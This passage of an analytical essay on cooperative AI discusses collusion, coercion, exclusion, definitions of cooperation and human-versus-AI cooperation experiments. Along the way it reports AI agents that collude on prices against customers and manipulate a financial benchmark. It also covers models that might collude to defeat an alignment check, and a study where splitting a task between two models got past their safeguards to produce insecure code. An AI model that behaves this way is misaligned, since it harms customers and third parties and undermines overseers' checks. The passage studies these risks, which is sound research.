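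If the skills overlap this much, an agent that scores well on a test of cooperation could also be good at coercion without the test showing it. The Cooperative AI Foundation has therefore funded a project by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop practical measures of coercive capability and model the risks that come with different levels of it. The grant is about 640,000 Swedish kronor and covers 2025 and 2026.

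Hammond and colleagues describe earlier experiments that measured related behavior. In one, an AI agent trained only to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which shows skill at misleading others. In another, language models running simulated countries escalated conflicts even when peaceful options were available. The second experiment measured readiness to be aggressive, not how much an agent can extract by threats.

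A more direct test could compare how much a target gives up to an agent when the agent can make threats and when it can't. The agent could persuade and bargain in both cases, so the difference would come from the threats. But a small difference could mean that the agent was bad at coercion or that it chose not to use it.

### Shutting others out

A group can also harm outsiders without threatening or overcharging them, by keeping them away from something they need. When fish were scarce in Rehm's experiment, described in the previous section, the lake could feed only four of the five agents. An equal division would have given each agent only 5.6 of the 7 units it needed. After the group expelled one member, the other four could each have enough. The survivors cooperate better by any measure that covers only them, but the expelled agent bears all the harm.

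Exclusion can protect cooperation by punishing those who abuse it, as when an online marketplace bans a seller who doesn't deliver. But the expelled fishing agent may have done nothing wrong, and a program that cooperates only with its own copies excludes all other programs, however well they behave.

Better cooperation within a group can itself endanger those outside it. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of criminals who use cryptocurrencies and reputation systems to trade with strangers they would otherwise have no reason to trust. In international politics, a more united country can be a greater threat to its rivals.

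### Counting outsiders' welfare

An obvious remedy is to judge cooperation by its effects on everyone, including outsiders. If the programs in the simulated market gave customers' benefit as much weight as profit, they would not choose a price of 1.78 over 1.47.

But good conduct can also harm outsiders. When one firm cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.58, the other firm's profit falls from 32.3 to 21.4. A rule against harming outsiders would forbid the price cut and protect the cartel. Adding up everyone's gains and losses gives a better answer, since the total rises from 108.6 to 111.2. The sum requires a common unit, though, and measuring benefit in money gives more weight to customers who can pay more. Sellers also have little reason to use such programs voluntarily, because each would earn 22.3 instead of 32.3.

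### Choosing which skills to build

Researchers could instead concentrate on skills that help cooperation more than coercion, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest a few. Better communication is hard to use against an agent, because the agent can ignore a message that the sender loses nothing by sending. Trusted intermediaries and hardware that verifies observations help honest agents more than liars. Contracts need everyone's consent, whereas one side can make a threat alone.

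These safeguards protect the people taking part but not third parties. Enforceable contracts and a trusted intermediary would also help a cartel. The pricing programs cooperated without either, since they needed only to observe each other's prices and learn from experience.

Dafoe and colleagues also hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, and that larger cooperative groups have historically done better than smaller parasitic ones. The historical argument is the weakest, because a group's success doesn't show that it was good for the people it defeated or absorbed. Gains in coercive skill may not cancel out if attacking is easier than defending.

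In the simulated market, widely shared skill could reverse the price increase but couldn't fully protect the customers. If the customers could bargain as a group, they could pay the firms 24 to bring the price back down to 1.47. The firms would then have 68.6 and the customers 47.5, and both would be better off than at a price of 1.78. But the customers would still be 24 worse off than if the firms had never colluded.

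### Keeping some parties competing

Society often deliberately prevents cooperation, and competition law is the main example. Market designers can also prevent cooperation among AI agents. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which larger minimum steps between prices made collusion harder, as did changes to how the programs learned. Adding competitors also helps, though four competing Q-learning programs still captured over half of a monopoly's extra profit.

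It is hard to block collusion without blocking something useful. Hiding prices from rival firms would stop them from punishing price cuts, but customers need to see prices to find the cheapest seller, and rivals can look at the same website customers use.

Competition can also be the wrong remedy when rivals ought to work together. Companies racing to release powerful AI may all be safer if they agree on precautions, but competition authorities watch for agreements between competitors. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official wants to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they are a problem.

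## The argument for one problem, and the objections to it

Researchers mostly study pricing software, teams of coding agents and wars separately. Dafoe and colleagues argue that they would learn more by treating such cases as one problem. Their argument rests on five claims:

1. Cooperation and conflict are alternative outcomes of the same mixed-motive situations.
2. The same obstacles get in the way whether the parties are people, firms or machines.
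3. The same four capabilities help to overcome these obstacles: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.
4. As people delegate to AI agents, dealings between people become dealings between their agents, so the cases form one system.
5. A shared vocabulary will let results travel between fields.

The conclusion depends most on the last claim, a prediction about research, because problems can have a lot in common without being worth studying together. Living things obey the laws of chemistry, yet biologists and chemists work in separate departments. Dafoe and colleagues therefore call their field a "bet" about where conversations will be productive.

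### Two outcomes of one situation

In a footnote, Dafoe and colleagues suggest that parties cooperate when their actions benefit them all compared with some other result they could have reached. By this definition, parties can cooperate only if a worse result is also possible, so every opportunity to cooperate is also an opportunity to fail.

This makes the first claim true almost by definition, which is also its weakness. An overfished lake and a war both leave the parties worse off than they needed to be, but it doesn't follow that methods for managing fisheries would help much in preventing wars. Successful extortion doesn't fit the claim at all, because it can be efficient and most people would still call it conflict.

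A better defence is that attempts to promote one outcome often affect the other. Software that lets a buyer and a seller make binding promises also lets a blackmailer make binding threats. As explained in the fourth section, making failed negotiations less harmful can encourage tougher demands. Someone who studied only deals or only fights would miss the effects on the other.

But this defence doesn't cover agents that share a goal, which can miscoordinate even though their interests don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues point out that two people rarely have exactly the same goal, since even team-mates may each want to score the winning point, whereas developers can easily give two machines the same goal. So the cases that fit the first claim least well may be more common among machines than among people.

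### The same obstacles for people, firms and machines

Communication delays hinder both governments and robots. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow later installed a hotline. Messages between Earth and Mars take between 3 and 23 minutes, so NASA gives its Perseverance rover general directions and lets it navigate by itself. In both cases, parties that can't consult each other in time have to rely on what they settled beforehand. Private information and unenforceable promises, which Fearon uses to explain war between states, can also prevent a deal between two programs.

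Even so, Dafoe and colleagues expect interactions that involve machines to have "markedly different dynamics" from those among people. Hammond and colleagues likewise say that the underlying causes of failure aren't specific to AI, but that the forms they take and the possible solutions differ.

A reputation can be much less informative for an AI agent than for a person. A person's record helps predict their behaviour because they remain the same person, but an AI agent's operator can replace the underlying model overnight. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time and the later GPT-5 Mini only 6 per cent. A customer relying on an agent's record could therefore be judging it by a model it no longer uses. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative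 AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026) lists a poster based on work with the subtitle "Language Model Agents Lack Grounding for Reputation Mechanisms".

Firms have a similar problem, though. A restaurant can keep its name after a new owner has replaced the chef, so diners check the dates on reviews. Operators could likewise be required to announce when they change an agent's model. Comparing agents with individual people would not suggest this remedy, but somebody would still have to test whether it works for machines.

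### Four capabilities

The first capability is understanding, which includes knowing what others want. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers who each choose between two projects. The first researcher gets a payoff of 1 if they work together on either project, but −0.1 if she chooses project C alone. The second researcher prefers C whatever the first does. If the first researcher knows this, she chooses C and both get 1. If she doesn't, she will choose C only if she thinks the second is more than about 52 per cent likely to do so. Otherwise she chooses the other project, and she gets 0 while the second researcher gets 0.5.

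Communication lets parties share what they know, but it is often difficult to do this without revealing too much. Hospitals could help medical researchers by pooling patients' records, but they have good reason not to hand them over. Encryption can let the researchers train a model on the records without seeing them.

Commitment makes promises believable. Some American states have agreed to give all their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationally, but only once enough other states agree to do the same. Each state can therefore sign without risking being the only one to change its rules.

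Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that shape what people do. On some early file-sharing networks, users refused to send files to those who shared nothing. Designers can build the same rule into the software by slowing downloads for users who don't contribute.

The list helps identify what is missing. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both players already know the payoffs, and talking doesn't change them, so better understanding and communication won't help. One player could solve the problem by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does, and an institution such as a court could make that commitment binding.

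However, improving a capability can make cooperation harder even without the coercive uses described in the previous section. Suppose two players know that their prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds. In round ten, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both should defect. They then have none to protect in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that players who can't reason all the way back to the first round may do better than players who can.

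Affonso found part of this pattern in language models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent through round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, which may reflect a preference for cooperation or a failure to reason backwards from the end.

The same data are also evidence against treating cooperation as one general skill. Models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when bargaining over how to divide something. A developer who improves one behaviour therefore can't assume that the other will improve too.

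Dafoe and colleagues can reply that they call these capabilities necessary for many forms of cooperation and never claim that they guarantee it. That is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test. Their "understanding" includes habits that evolved without reasoning, and their "institutions" range from driving on the left to a national constitution. With categories this broad, almost any successful cooperation will involve at least one of the four. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask when cooperation fails than as a theory of why it succeeds.

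### Delegation joins the cases together

As the first section described, Dafoe and colleagues expect AI assistants to handle more and more of people's dealings with one another.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) imagines where this could lead on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three rival reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices because demand looks high. Although every system has done what its owner wanted, hundreds of people can't get a table while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full.

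Both people and software adapt. In another of their examples, junior radiologists learn to read scans that an AI system has annotated, while senior ones lose practice and catch fewer of its mistakes. The system then learns from doctors who mostly confirm what it suggested. Testing it on old scans would not reveal this, because those were read by doctors who had trained without it.

One group of researchers need not study every part of a system just because the parts affect each other. Brakes, road design and driving habits together determine how many people die in traffic, but different experts work on each. Dafoe and colleagues also divide the work, leaving alignment largely outside their field. The fourth claim also depends on how much people delegate to agents that deal with strangers, and most multi-agent systems in use are still teams working for one principal.

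The claim does support more testing of whole systems. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a fixed test can't predict how a system will perform in deployment when other parties will respond to it. They propose tests with partners and rivals that adapt to the system during the test. Such testing would require some researchers to understand several parts at once, though most could continue to specialise.

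### The bet on a shared vocabulary

According to Dafoe and colleagues, researchers aren't having useful conversations about cooperation because they lack a common goal, a unified theory and vocabulary, and occasions to talk across fields. They see the citation analysis in the first section as a sign of missed opportunities, because 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with only 2 to 4 per cent in papers from other fields.

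This shows that machine learning researchers paid relatively more attention to contests such as chess, as far as keywords can identify the papers. But at least 85 per cent of their multi-agent citations were to other topics. The analysis is also from 2020, before researchers began testing language models on social dilemmas in large numbers. Above all, it measures which topics researchers cited, while the bet is about whether ideas from one field help another. A more relevant study would count how often AI papers borrow from economics or psychology, and check whether the ones that borrow produce better results.

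Work on pure conflict can contribute to cooperation. Poker researchers developed counterfactual regret minimisation, a method in which a program learns by working out how much better it would have done with other actions. Others later used it to improve performance in games with mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues mention this example, which supports their belief that results from one kind of game can apply to another.

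It also suggests an objection, because researchers used this method before the field had a name. Rosenschein and Genesereth were already borrowing the self-interested agent from economics in 1985, so perhaps researchers find what they need without a new field. The founders would have to answer that a common vocabulary would make such borrowing faster or more frequent. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how research since 2020 would have gone without the field.

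A recent case shows how hard it is to tell whether cooperative AI deserves credit for an idea. Srinivasan and colleagues explained the failures of AI teams by diffusion of responsibility, which the psychologists Darley and Latané had studied in bystanders in 1968. Putting one agent in charge of safety, as this explanation suggested, helped. The paper also cites the founding texts of cooperative AI, but the citations don't show that those texts led Srinivasan and colleagues to the psychology.

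### Contradictory definitions

Cooperative AI is meant to provide a shared vocabulary, so its researchers should agree on what "cooperation" means. In *Cooperative AI*, an essay for beginners, an employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation recalls collecting six descriptions of the field while preparing for a job interview there. Some were about building agents that can cooperate, some were about tools for groups of people, and others included any AI research that helps explain cooperation. The employee found this frustrating but later concluded that the field was too new to have an agreed definition.

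Newer papers define cooperation in still more ways. *CooperBench* defines it as work towards a shared goal in which one party may altruistically help another beyond its own responsibilities. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) distinguishes coordination, such as deciding which side of the road to drive on, from cooperation, such as keeping to that side even when crossing over would help a driver overtake. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, a process that can include competition between individuals.

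Suppose two booking assistants with different clients agree to reserve one table each, and both keep the agreement. Dafoe and colleagues would call this cooperation. *CooperBench* defines cooperation as requiring a shared goal, which the assistants don't have. *Teaming Up with AI* treats making the plan as coordination and counts only keeping to it as cooperation. If two rival sellers undercut each other and customers benefit, Trivedi and colleagues could count the rivalry as part of society's cooperation, even though the sellers make each other worse off.

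Disagreement about what "cooperation" means is especially damaging here because the founders wanted a "technically precise" scope and offered a common vocabulary as a main benefit. Other fields can do well without settled definitions, as biology has despite disagreement about what a species is. Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, co-wrote both the 2020 agenda and the 2026 paper that defines cooperation differently. Researchers can still compare results if they say exactly what they measured, but readers can't tell from the word "cooperation" alone whether two papers are about the same thing.

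### Whether alignment should come first

*Cooperative AI* also considers whether the field is just alignment under another name, since an agent that achieves its goals in ways that are good for everyone sounds like an aligned one. The essay answers that two groups with perfectly aligned systems can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma, as the fifth section showed with the restaurant assistants.

That makes the problems different, but it doesn't settle which is more urgent. An AI system that ignores its principal can't represent that principal in a negotiation, so progress on cooperation may be of little use if alignment fails. Hammond and colleagues accept that the problem of making even one advanced system safe is far from solved, and that several systems are strictly more complex. A reader could reasonably conclude that researchers should solve the simpler problem first.

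The best reason not to wait is that many proposals for solving the simpler problem already use several AI systems. In some, one system checks another's work, which can fail if the two collude. Hammond and colleagues found very little research on how robust these schemes are. A commenter on *Cooperative AI* also worried that making AI systems more cooperative could help them collude against an alignment scheme that would otherwise have worked. If so, each kind of research can undo the other's results, so both need to be studied.

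Testing systems one at a time can also miss dangers that appear when someone combines them. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others in which a user wanted code with deliberate security holes. Alone, a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them each succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. When the user divided the work between them, they succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

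Trivedi and colleagues go further and call it unhelpful to focus on getting an AI system's objective right, because a system with the right objective can still cause harm when others adapt to it. This is too strong. Their restaurant story shows only that good objectives aren't enough. Objectives still matter, because the evening could have been worse with bad ones.

They also answer critics who would rather rely on one well-aligned system than on many that might race or collude. They reply that even a single system would have to deal with people, institutions and older software, and that if its alignment were slightly wrong, nothing else would be there to correct it. That is a good argument against relying on one system, but it doesn't show that many systems would be safer.

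Some critics think that research on cooperation can wait until something goes seriously wrong. Dafoe and colleagues reply that early choices of norms and protocols are hard to reverse. This is a reason to start some of the work now, especially on standards that AI agents will soon share. It doesn't establish how many researchers should leave alignment to work on cooperation, and none of these texts contains an estimate.

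### Whether stronger AI will cooperate by itself

More capable AI systems may find deals that people overlook, monitor agreements and mediate disputes. Markets could help too, if customers abandon agents that ruin their deals. Cooperation might then improve without a special field to study it.

As the third section explained, Hammond and colleagues expect greater ability to reduce miscoordination but warn that it may make conflict and collusion worse. For example, an assistant that can book every restaurant in town within minutes can cause other people more trouble than one that can't. AI systems may also settle human disputes but then have more complicated ones among themselves, much as adults can stop children fighting but still fight each other.

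Affonso's data fit the distinction between the two kinds of failure. All 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination, but their rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation rose from 8 to 57 per cent over several generations of Google's models, but fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent in OpenAI's small models.

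However, the data don't show that capability makes models less cooperative. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its small ones about 40 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, far more often than the small GPT-5 models. The models tested are months older than the best ones now available. The results are evidence that more capable models aren't automatically more cooperative, and that a developer's training choices can make models much more or much less cooperative.

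Competition between developers will not necessarily reward cooperation either. According to Trivedi and colleagues, selection favours cooperators when the same identifiable partners meet repeatedly and can punish cheats before the damage builds up. AI agents often deal with strangers through intermediaries, and their operators can retrain them or hide behind new accounts. The optimists have a stronger case where a marketplace provides lasting identities and records.

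Stronger AI could therefore solve part of the problem unaided. At the Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school in August 2026, Lewis Hammond advised researchers to consider, before choosing a problem, how future capabilities will change its importance. On this reasoning, teaching agents to read their messages on time is a poor long-term research topic, and detecting collusion is a better one.

### What would confirm or refute the bet

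The argument for treating cooperation with AI agents and with humans as one problem would be stronger if results from one setting predicted results in another. For example, researchers could rank several training methods by how well the resulting agents work with unfamiliar AI partners, then repeat the test with people. If the rankings matched across many tasks, including some with mixed motives, work on one kind of partner would help with the other. If the rankings were unrelated, studying the two separately would be better. *CooperBench* proposes that both kinds of cooperation rely on the same abilities, but tests only pairs of AI agents.

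Zhang and colleagues come closest to this test. Their cooking agent, which trained only with AI partners, scored highest both with AI agents it had not trained with and with 73 people. This is evidence of transfer, but in a game where both players have the same goal.

The evidence is less clear when motives are mixed. Anwar and Georgalos had people play with an AI partner, using the same payoffs and number of games as an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler in which people played with each other. In both experiments, a chat before the first round greatly increased cooperation. Chatting before every round increased it further between people but made almost no additional difference with an AI partner. The comparison isn't exact, because players in the earlier experiment received a wrong report of their partner's action one time in ten.

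Anwar and Georgalos also describe a study by Kasberger and others that compared people with Q-learning programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The chance of another round and the reward for cooperating influenced both groups, although the programs used different strategies and cooperated less when cooperating was risky. In an earlier version of the study, these incentives had little effect on two copies of GPT-3.5.

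Keeping the same partner is another incentive that works for people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Most language models showed little difference or the opposite pattern. Microsoft's Phi cooperated 28 per cent of the time with fixed partners and 50 per cent with changing ones. Some of the others cooperated almost all the time, so a fixed partner could hardly have made them more cooperative.

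| Finding | First setting | Second setting | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent is the best partner in a cooking game | With unfamiliar AI agents | With people | Yes |
| A first chat increases cooperation | Between people: by 53 points | People with GPT-5.2: by 35 points | Yes |
| Further chats increase it more | Between people: yes | People with GPT-5.2: by less than 1 point | No |
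| Better incentives increase cooperation | Between people: yes | Q-learning programs: yes; GPT-3.5: hardly | In part |
| A fixed partner increases cooperation | Between people: by 28 points | Language models: mostly little change or a decrease | Mostly no |

These results neither confirm nor refute the bet. Several broad findings carried over, but details that matter to a designer, such as when to let the parties talk, often didn't. Some of the failures with language models came from old or small models, and newer ones may respond to incentives more like people do.

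Most of these comparisons were also made after the fact. A stronger test would ask specialists in human cooperation and specialists in AI agents to predict the results of new experiments with mixed pairs, first separately and then together. If the joint predictions were no better than the separate ones, the case for a common field would be much weaker, even if the problems look similar in theory.
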